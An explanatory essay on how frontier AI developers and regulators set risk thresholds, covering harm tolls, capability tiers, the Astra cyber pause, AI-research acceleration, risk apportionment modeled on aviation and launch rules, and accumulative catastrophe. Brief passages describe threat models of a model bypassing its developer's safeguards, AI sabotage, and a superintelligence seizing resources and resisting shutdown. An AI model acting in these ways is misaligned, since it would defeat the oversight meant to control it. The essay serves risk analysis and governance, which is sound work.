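All of these baselines are fixed, so improvements in rival models don't make a threshold harder to reach. OpenAI could still relax its safeguard requirements if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

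### The same tests for 50 deaths and for thousands

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the critique of the EU's market test, objects that companies do not justify the numbers in their safety frameworks. OpenAI says it set a high threshold because the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, but that doesn't explain why the figure is thousands of deaths rather than hundreds or millions.

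OpenAI's definition also implies an odd exchange rate between casualties and financial damage. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, each person killed or gravely injured corresponds to $100 million in damage. The equivalent figure for SB 53 is $20 million.

OpenAI's two frameworks support Kasirzadeh's objection. The older one sets a harm threshold with at least 40 times as many casualties as the newer one and at least 200 times as much damage. The lower harm threshold should come with lower capability thresholds, because a model presumably needs less ability to help kill 51 people than to help kill thousands. But OpenAI uses the same capability thresholds in both. In the newer framework, Tier 2 for biological weapons repeats the older framework's High threshold almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical one. The tiers for cyberattacks follow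 the same pattern.

OpenAI could reply that using one test for different death tolls makes sense for pathogens. The model's help may end once a novice has a working weapon, and the death toll then depends on the disease and the response to it, so the same ability could lead to 60 deaths or 60,000. The reply is weaker for cyberattacks, where the damage depends heavily on how many systems the model can break into and how well their owners protect them.

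The numerical thresholds still influence which areas a company studies. OpenAI left persuasion out of its older framework because of its definition of severe harm, while the newer one includes harmful manipulation, one of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI's work on manipulation is at an early stage, and the company thinks monitoring a model after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

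Better-justified harm thresholds would still need a limit on probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, found that companies generally neither set such a limit nor specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. It scored OpenAI 0% for a fully numerical risk tolerance. A company that writes the threshold, designs the test and judges the result has many chances to be lenient with itself, as respondents to the 2025 survey of 166 experts warned.

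A lower harm threshold does not necessarily make a policy stricter. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the lower death toll, and California can penalize the company for failing to follow it because OpenAI has named it as its framework under SB 53. But the document's main rule on risk is that OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The rule about halting development at the Critical level comes from the Preparedness Framework, which uses the higher death toll.

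According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, made a similar complaint about the company's compliance framework. Calvin called it a weaker alternative to the main policy and objected that it contains no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally.

### When a model reaches the threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to deal with a model that might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

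OpenAI's then-unreleased model Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out that it met the threshold. OpenAI isolated its testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* dates the announcement of the pause to 7 August. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

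This is how capability thresholds should work. OpenAI acted on test results without waiting for a disaster or estimating a death toll, and its uncertainty made it more cautious.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It therefore had to decide what safeguards were adequate when it already had a model that might need them. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organizations to evaluate Astra before release, but it set its own security standard for resuming work.

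### Thresholds for AI that speeds up research

All three companies also have thresholds for models that accelerate AI research. The concern is that faster progress, though it does not injure anyone by itself, could produce every other kind of dangerous ability before anyone had prepared safeguards.

The companies set different thresholds for the acceleration of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's requires either a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, or models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Google's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no multiple.

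Progress compounds, so doubling its rate more than doubles the gain in a year. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. A full year at five times the normal rate would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached an earlier research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. It has since reworded the current threshold twice. The July wording covers the case where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic would not count this as reaching the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating.

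In November, the evaluation group METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic declared in a filing with US financial regulators that it had met the threshold for a doubled pace of progress. According to the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding, with some uncertainty, that it had not met the threshold. Zinner points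 out that the two statements are compatible, because the filing concerns the company's expected progress and the assessment covers only one model.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it.

A model that crosses Anthropic's threshold mainly faces more scrutiny. The company must obtain an outside review of any risk report covering such a model if the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. It commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may still pause in other cases. None of these decisions depends on a casualty figure.

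### Eight kinds of intolerable risk

Raman and colleagues offer an alternative that does not depend on one severity for everything. They start from the Seoul commitments, which refer to "intolerable" risks, and recommend thresholds in eight categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity
- discrimination
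- socioeconomic disruption.

The first three overlap with areas that the companies already test. Discrimination is different because it can be intolerable without killing anyone, so a death toll would not be a sensible measure of it.

It is also easier to test for. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model discriminates against women when screening job applications. Testers can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rejection rates. If the model rejects women twice as often as men, the testers have measured something very close to the harm itself. In biology, they can measure only an ability that might contribute to a harm years later.

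The company would still have to decide how large a difference was intolerable, and Kasirzadeh's objection would apply to that number too. Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds because data on new capabilities is limited and the risks keep changing. They would rather have a rough limit before the harm occurs than an exact one afterwards. Their approach is sensible if the company explains its choice of limit and revises it when better evidence arrives, because a rough number can otherwise easily become permanent.

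A broad list also has drawbacks. Staff who test for eight kinds of harm have less time for each, and models will cross a threshold for toxicity far more often than one for nuclear weapons. If both led to the same response, a company would either withdraw models constantly or stop taking its thresholds seriously. The response therefore has to vary with the harm. A company might need to retrain a biased screening tool before an employer could use it, but halt development of a model that could design a new pathogen.

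### Local limits or routes to one outcome?

Most thresholds for separate risk areas are global rather than local, because they cover different causes of the same harm. OpenAI's categories, for example, separate biological weapons from cyberattacks, but the harm in both is thousands of deaths, wherever those deaths occur. A threshold that a hospital sets for its own work, by contrast, is local.

One risk can also increase another. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking abilities that could also act by itself for long periods might bypass OpenAI's safeguards and undermine the company's ability to track all the other risks. Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The research thresholds are similar, because they matter only for what faster progress might lead to.

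The shared outcome is not always global. Anthropic's current definition comes close to a global threshold, but thresholds of thousands of deaths or 50 deaths are far below one. A few thresholds are closer to local. For example, an employer could set its own limit for discrimination in hiring, and a bank could set a different limit for loans.

OpenAI has also proposed thresholds that do not depend on risk areas. *People must remain in control of the future* recommends that developers agree on shared limits based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each level, and at the first level they would have to show that people could still monitor the model.

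A limit based on perplexity could cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which is an advantage if the aim is to prevent one global outcome. But perplexity is an even less direct measure of harm than a test of laboratory skills. Nobody knows what score corresponds to a thousand deaths or to a permanent loss of human control.

A hospital cannot tell from any of this whether a model is safe for its patients. If a widely used model gave wrong doses that killed 5,000 people, the harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition, but tests for weapons, hacking and self-improvement would not have covered the error. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many harms outside the framework. The hospital would still need to test the model on its own prescriptions, against its own threshold.

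## Adding local risks up and dividing an overall limit

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use AI to set drug doses, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a failure that kills 10 patients. Every hospital's managers have considered and accepted that risk. The risk to the country as a whole still depends on whether the failures are connected.

If each hospital has its own system and the failures are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one hospital has a fatal failure in a given year. No single failure would kill close to 50 people, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. Total deaths in a year would exceed 50 only if six or more hospitals had fatal failures, which would happen about once in 1,700 years.

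Now suppose that every hospital uses the same model, and that a fault in it always appears everywhere at once. The yearly chance of a failure falls to 0.1%, but that failure kills 10,000 people. Each hospital still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10 patients, so managers who studied only their own hospital could not tell the two situations apart.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of at least one failure | Deaths in each failure | Expected deaths a year |
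|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate systems | 63% | 10 | 10 |
| Ten models, each in 100 hospitals | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| One model in every hospital | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

### Formulas for adding risks

Call the hospitals' chances of failure p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. If the failures are independent, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The product is the chance that no hospital fails, much like the product that Plaut and colleagues' learning agent tries to keep high. For the 1,000 separate systems, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

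Without independence, the individual chances are not enough to give an exact answer, but they do give limits:

largest single pᵢ ≤ P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The upper limit holds regardless of how the failures are connected. Adding the chances counts a year with three failures three times, so the sum can be too high but never too low. In the hospital example the sum is 100%, so the upper limit is uninformative. If each hospital's chance were one in a million, the sum would be 0.1%, almost exactly the answer for independent failures. The upper limit is most useful when the individual risks are very small.

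Expected deaths are easier to add. If failure i kills hᵢ people, then

expected deaths = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ,

whether or not the failures are connected, which is why the last column of the table is the same in every row. Expected harm does at least put a ceiling on the chance of a large disaster, known as Markov's inequality:

P(deaths ≥ D) ≤ expected deaths ÷ D.

With 10 expected deaths a year, the chance of 10,000 or more in one year cannot exceed 0.1%. The single shared model reaches that maximum, so by this measure it is the worst possible arrangement. If the hospitals use separate, independent systems, the chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰.

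Most real cases lie between fully local and fully shared risk. Suppose that nine-tenths of each hospital's risk has local causes, such as badly entered patient records, and one-tenth comes from a fault that all the hospitals share. The chance of at least one failure in a year falls only slightly, from 63% to 59%. But there is now a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths, almost all of it due to the shared fault.

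Jackson and colleagues found that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at one step of a harmful task is probably good at the other steps too. Representing the connections between parameters quickly becomes laborious, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

Adding the chances avoids that work, but the sum covers only the dangers on the list, so it can understate the total risk even when it overstates the combined chance of those dangers. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model of a few selected scenarios may systematically underestimate the total. They consider such lower bounds useful for comparing safety measures but poorly suited to setting thresholds.

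### Dividing a limit into shares

A regulator can also work in reverse, dividing an overall limit into local ones, which engineers call apportionment. Suppose a health ministry will accept a 1% chance per year of a fatal AI failure anywhere in its 1,000 hospitals. If it divides that risk equally, each hospital's limit is 1 in 100,000 per year. The total then stays within 1% however the hospitals' failures are connected, because it can't exceed the sum of the local risks. Each hospital's limit is now a hundred times stricter than the one its own managers set.

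Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) say in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that, other things equal, a limit should be stricter the fewer scenarios it covers, because those scenarios make up a smaller part of the overall risk. Likewise, a monthly limit should be stricter than a yearly one. For AI, they suggest that a 12-month period may fit the business cycle, but warn that it would leave out harms that take several years to prepare.

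The rule allows unequal shares. A large city hospital gives far more doses than a village clinic, so an equal limit for each would require each dose in the city to be much safer. The ministry could divide the 1% in proportion to the number of patients, or give more of it to hospitals where reducing risk further would cost the most.

Dividing an overall limit requires someone to be responsible for that limit. Nobody is for the most capable AI models, because each company sets its own thresholds. If ten developers each accepted a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster, the total yearly chance could reach 1%. An eleventh developer with the same policy would raise it further, even if every developer stayed within its own threshold.

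The ministry's split also controls only how often failures happen. If all the hospitals used one model and met the new limit, the yearly chance of a failure would be 1 in 100,000, far below the 1% the ministry was willing to accept. But that failure would still kill 10,000 people. A ministry that cares about the size of a disaster needs a separate limit for large ones.

### Rocket launches: from three limits to one

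The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to limit the expected number of public casualties per launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and the blast wave from a distant explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The companies affected argued about the change in public. The current reentry rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still combines the three hazards.

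The old limits add up to 90 in a million and the new one is 100 in a million, so the total hardly changed. The main difference is that lower risks from some hazards can now offset a higher risk from another. A launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and only 5 in a million from each of the other hazards would have broken the old debris limit, but it meets the new overall limit. This makes sense if the aim is to limit how many people get hurt, regardless of the cause.

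The FAA also decided to express the limit to one significant figure, so a launch with a calculated risk of 149 in a million passes because the risk rounds down to 1 in 10,000. ACTA, one of the companies that commented, objected that this made the real limit 50% higher than what the US Air Force and NASA allow in practice. The FAA replied that the calculations are too uncertain for the difference to be meaningful. For one launch of a Delta II rocket, valid methods had given chances of failure ranging from under 2% to over 4%. For a new rocket that has had two successful flights, one standard method gives a 28% chance of failure, and there is about a one in five chance that the true figure is at least twice as high.

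ACTA suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which would have kept the real limit at 95 in a million, but the FAA rejected it for implying too much precision. The FAA is right about the precision, but a regulator that is unsure of its estimates has at least as good a reason to round in the public's favor as in the operator's. The question of which way to round will also arise for AI, where the estimates are much rougher.

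Another company, Orbital Sciences, wanted the FAA to base its limits on the highest risk that past launches had imposed without hurting anyone. The FAA refused. It noted that the limit for any one member of the public is one in a million and that the United States had conducted no more than a few thousand launches. A record without casualties was therefore to be expected. The hospitals would have the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that each met a limit of 1 in 100,000, all 1,000 of them would have to run for about 300 years without a failure.

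### Splitting an activity to get a second allowance

The FAA's 2016 rule gave launch and reentry separate "risk budgets" of 1 in 10,000 each. A mission that goes into orbit and returns can therefore impose twice the risk of one that only goes up. The FAA separated the budgets because launch and reentry are separate events, and because a single budget made the reentry calculation depend on the chance that the launch would fail.

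Sierra Nevada, a space company, asked for two budgets on suborbital flights as well. XCOR, which planned such flights, argued against this because a suborbital vehicle comes down about four minutes after it goes up, and nobody can call off the descent in between. The FAA agreed with XCOR and kept a single budget for the whole flight.

Giving each new part its own full allowance raises the total permitted risk, so a drafter who divides a limit should want a reason for the split, such as a real decision about whether to go ahead with the next part. An AI company that counted training, internal use and public release as three activities, each with a full allowance, would triple the risk it could impose. Separate allowances could still be justified, but only if the company was prepared to stop after each stage.

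Splitting an overall limit can also leave some risks uncovered. ACTA pointed out that neither budget covered a spacecraft that failed its health check in orbit and later fell to Earth out of control. The FAA agreed but said the law lets it license only deliberate reentries.

None of these limits restricts the number of launches. A hundred launches a year, each at the limit, would produce 0.01 expected casualties, and a thousand would produce 0.1. The FAA planned to review the standard periodically, considering the number of launches among other things. A similar standard for AI would need frequent review because AI spreads so fast.

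### Aircraft: a limit that rests on a guess

The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic aircraft failures also comes from apportionment. *AMJ 25.1309*, European guidance on aircraft systems, starts from a target for the whole aircraft: no more than one serious accident from system failures in 10 million flight-hours. But nobody could tell whether a design met this target until engineers had analyzed every system on board. The guidance therefore assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that about 100 different failure conditions could prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, and gives each an equal share:

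1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion.

Dividing the limit has a large practical advantage, because the engineers who design the landing gear can check their own work without waiting for the people who design the autopilot. But the total is only as reliable as the guess about how many failure conditions there are. An aircraft with 300 failure conditions could meet the limit for every one of them and still have three times the intended risk. The number is even harder to guess for a general-purpose AI model, because people use it for tasks that its developer never listed.

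The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), shows how engineers handle the next level down. Several combinations of broken parts may lead to the same catastrophic condition, and their combined probability should be about one in a billion per flight-hour or less. In one example from the guidance, the probabilities of seven combinations add up to about 0.9 in a billion, which is within the limit, but the design still fails.

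One part can stay broken unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours. The chance that it has already broken is 4 in 1,000, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 that a separate rule sets for hidden failures of this kind. Without that rule, an aircraft could meet its overall limit while often flying one failure away from disaster. A hospital that relied on a pharmacist to catch the software's mistakes would need a similar rule, because the pharmacist's checks might lapse for months before the software made a dangerous error. Under the guidance, designers should also explain their precautions against failures with a common cause, and assess the aircraft as a whole after assessing each system.

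### Choosing the unit

Aviation measures risk per hour, the nuclear industry per plant-year, and the FAA's space rules per launch. The choice of unit affects what a limit permits. Suppose a braking system has a 1 in 100 million chance of failing catastrophically on each landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is one in a billion per hour, which would meet aviation's limit. But the FAA tells engineers not to average the risk when a failure matters only in one phase of flight. They must instead divide the risk per flight by one hour, which puts the braking system over the limit by a factor of ten.

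Averages could mislead in the same way for a chatbot. Most of its conversations might be about recipes and homework, so its average chance of encouraging suicide would be tiny even if the chance was high in conversations with suicidal users. A limit on the chance per conversation with a user at risk of suicide would be harder to check but much more informative.

A limit per use also lets the total risk grow with use. A chatbot with a billion conversations a day and a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe in each would cause about one catastrophe a day. Copying the aviation figure into an AI policy without changing the unit would therefore set a limit that is far too lax, even though the figure sounds extremely strict.

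### Limits for one person and for many

Regulators of dangerous industries often set one limit for the risk to each individual and another for the risk that a single accident kills many people. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, British regulators usually require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

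In the United States, the individual risk limit for nuclear power applies to people within one mile of the plant, and the societal limit applies to everyone within 50 miles. The individual limit protects the plant's neighbors, whose much higher risk would not show up in an average over the whole region. The societal limit covers accidents that expose many people to a small risk.

The hospital example shows why one limit cannot cover both local and global risk. Suppose that each hospital treats 10,000 patients a year. A patient then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being treated in a year with a failure and, if one occurs, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among the 10 who die. The patient's overall risk of dying this way is therefore one in a million, which is the yearly limit that many regulators use for individual risk. The hospitals would meet that limit whether they had 1,000 separate systems or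 shared one model.

Regulators tell those cases apart with a chart called an F/N diagram. Its horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and its vertical axis shows the frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a downward-sloping line, and an activity must stay below it at every point. If the line requires accidents with ten times as many deaths to be exactly ten times rarer, it gives large and small accidents equal weight in expected deaths. A steeper line is stricter about large accidents.

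Regulators agree much less on these lines than on individual risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A British body treated one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 100,000 times stricter at both levels. Scope may explain some of the gap, since a limit for one tunnel covers less than a limit for a whole trade.

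The shared hospital model has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing more than 1,000 people, ten times the level considered unacceptable under the British limit. The separate systems cannot cause an accident that large, but they might still exceed the limit for smaller accidents, because they would kill 10 people about once a year.

AI policy could use an F/N line to join local and global thresholds. A single curve could set how rare accidents with 10, 10,000 and 830 million deaths must be, without defining only one of those numbers as catastrophic. Somebody would still have to choose how steeply the line falls, and the Swiss and British figures suggest that reasonable regulators could choose very different slopes.

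### Converting cyber thresholds into yearly harm

AI has no agreed overall limit to divide, but Anterola and colleagues have tried to add up the risks from cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm, so nobody can directly say which is stricter. Anterola and colleagues translate such thresholds into one unit, dollars of expected harm a year. For each of ten kinds of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then add up the increases due to AI. These increases need to be absolute amounts rather than percentages because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

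The starting point is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defense but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported much lower losses to the FBI in 2024, $16.6 billion, but many victims report nothing and the FBI's figure isn't a worldwide estimate.

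For one of the ten kinds, for example, Anterola and colleagues assume that without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year at one type of attack on large companies. Half of them succeed and each success does $4 million of damage, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 5,000 more attempts, of which 60% would succeed. The additional harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

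For all ten kinds, the additional harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an ordinary online interface. For other kinds of release, this figure is multiplied by a factor, which is two if the weights are published, because anyone could then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year | Range for a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
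|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights published | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| The public, online | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

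Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. To bring the baseline total of $67.9 billion below $1 billion, a company would have to cut the model's effective exposure to less than about 1.5% of what public access allows. They call this a target for auditors to check, not evidence that any existing safeguards achieve it. The target would be about 7% at the low end of the baseline's range and 0.7% at the high end.

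### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Apart from the $500 billion, most of the inputs are assumptions made by Anterola and colleagues. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to the baseline. The multipliers for different kinds of access have no published source, including the ones that make approved customers look about 200 times safer than the public. For the attack on large companies, the 60% success rate comes from a test in which the model completed 6 of 10 attempts. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied estimates for each step, they got 8.4%, and they do not resolve the difference. The lower rate would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

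Applying the higher success rate only to the 5,000 added attempts lowers the estimate. If criminals used AI for all 55,000 attempts and succeeded 60% of the time, the additional harm from this kind of attack would be $32 billion, not $12 billion. But the calculation leaves out AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from simpler attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

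About 73% of the total comes from those simpler attacks, which are numerous and individually small, so the total depends little on what the most capable models can do. By the same method, a model that never completed the test would still add $49.9 billion a year, about 50 times the comparison figure. A company cannot use a limit that nearly every recent model exceeds to decide which model needs new safeguards. Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their proposed capability threshold on the test itself. Safeguards would begin once a model could complete it at all, whatever the dollar estimate.

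The comparison with SB 53 is harder to defend because the $67.9 billion is an annual total, while the law's $1 billion must come from one incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough reference point. In their inputs, only two of the ten kinds of attack do more than $1 billion of damage on average, and together these contribute about $10 million of the $67.9 billion. On those assumptions, AI would add one such attack roughly every 380 years. A third kind averages $500 million, and AI would add one of those about every three years, so an unusually bad one could pass $1 billion sooner.

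The same inputs therefore put the model's yearly harm at 68 times the reference figure, but make a single qualifying incident fairly unlikely in any given year. A legislature could reasonably limit yearly harm as well, since $67.9 billion of fraud and theft would hurt many people. But it would have to choose a number for that purpose, because the $1 billion figure comes from a law about single disasters and nobody has argued for it as a yearly limit.

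Rough estimates like these can still help people choose between options. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may give different estimates of total damage but rank safety measures in the same order. Restricting access would probably reduce harm under almost any plausible inputs, even if nobody knows whether harm would fall to 1.5%.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require outside assessors, and ask each to estimate only one part of the chain, to guard against companies choosing favorable inputs. An assessor who estimates the number of attempts without seeing the other figures would find it hard to steer the total below a limit.

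### No number for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons, counting casualties instead of dollars, and could not produce a figure. Records of past attacks provide some check on each term for cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete success rate, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these terms, but there are no past outcomes to test their estimates against.

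Estimating the risk is difficult partly because success requires several steps, so the chances multiply. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success at one step and a 1% chance at another, or 0.5% overall. AI that made the easier step certain would raise the total only to 1%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the hardest steps, about which existing tests provide the least evidence. Multiplying can also understate the risk when there is more than one way to complete a step, because someone who fails with one method may succeed with another.

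Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a limit might look like without setting one. A model would reach it if experts' estimates, with their uncertainty included, showed that the model had raised the chance of success by an agreed factor, such as two, and that the increase came from the hardest steps. They think the missing estimates should be collected next. Even a finished limit would concern attacks far deadlier than SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the law without reaching the limit.

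Even in aviation, this kind of calculation doesn't work for some equipment. The FAA exempts emergency slides and emergency lighting from its general limits on probability because evacuations vary too much to estimate how likely a given failure is to matter. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. A regulator could do the same for AI and biology by requiring specific safeguards on any model with certain abilities, without waiting for an estimate of how many people the safeguards would save.

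## When local limits hold and the whole still fails

A health ministry can divide its risk limit among 1,000 hospitals because a dosing error in one hospital does not usually endanger patients in the next. Other AI harms raise the risk elsewhere. A cyberattack on a power company can leave hospitals running on backup generators, and convincing fake videos make it harder for officials to warn the public about the blackout. When harms interact this way, every hospital and company can stay within its own limit while the system-level risk (the total risk to society from all AI models, developers and uses) becomes intolerable.

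Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, pointed out that risks to individuals can become catastrophic by accumulating or by being correlated. Risks are correlated when, for example, a thousand hospitals share one faulty model. Accumulation is harder to see because no single failure has to be large.

### Small harms that accumulate

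Suppose a country's repair crews can fix ten serious digital failures a day, and six industries each keep to a limit of two failures a day. If every industry reaches its limit, twelve systems fail each day and the backlog grows by two. After a month, about 60 systems are out of order, although no industry has exceeded its limit. The limits don't account for all six industries sharing the same repair crews.

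In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that a process like this could end in an existential catastrophe. Most writing on the subject has assumed what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Toby Ord, for example, treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that add up to a bad outcome. The usual example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes resources and stops anyone from switching it off, because both help it make paperclips.

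Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. The two hypotheses are compatible, and Kasirzadeh wants researchers to study both.

### Failures that spread from one system to another

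Accumulation is more dangerous when one failure causes others. Kasirzadeh examines this with systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a connected whole affect each other. The analysis follows a disruption through four stages: something small goes wrong, its effects spread through the connections between systems, they grow as they spread, and eventually the whole network changes abruptly.

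Effects can grow in two ways. In an error cascade, one AI system produces a mistake and other systems build on it. In a feedback loop, a problem's effects make the original problem worse. In Kasirzadeh's example, a government increases AI surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds by increasing surveillance again.

Simple arithmetic shows why the connections matter so much. If each failure causes r further failures on average, and r is below 1, then one initial failure leads to an average total of

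1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r).

The average total is two failures when r is 0.5, ten when r is 0.9, and a hundred when r is 0.99. If r reaches 1, the average total has no upper limit in this model. A company could therefore keep its own rate of initial failures constant for years while society became far more fragile because other companies had connected more of their systems to that company's. A limit on each company's failures would not reflect this added fragility.

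Such cascades have happened outside AI. Kasirzadeh cites research on trading errors that set off chains of automated responses in financial markets, and on the failures that spread through electricity grids in 2003. The AI versions, such as corrupted data passing through shared training pipelines, are hypothetical. They are plausible because companies build AI systems on top of one another, but we can't infer how large r is for AI from the evidence on grids and markets.

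Kasirzadeh applies the analysis to the economy, politics and the military. The two hypotheses differ on how a disruption moves through these parts of society.

| | Decisive route | Accumulative route |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems of different kinds |
| How it spreads | Rapidly, into every important part of society | Through particular groups of connected systems, whose problems then interact |
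| Why society does not recover | The AI gains power with each step and nothing checks it | Each disruption leaves less capacity to absorb the next |

### A scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh describes a "perfect storm" in 2040 to show how the accumulative route might work. The scenario is called MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

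By then, AI systems run much of daily life. Fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices to steal identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Constant surveillance has led people to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

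Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets that were already unstable collapse. Riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust their governments or each other, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

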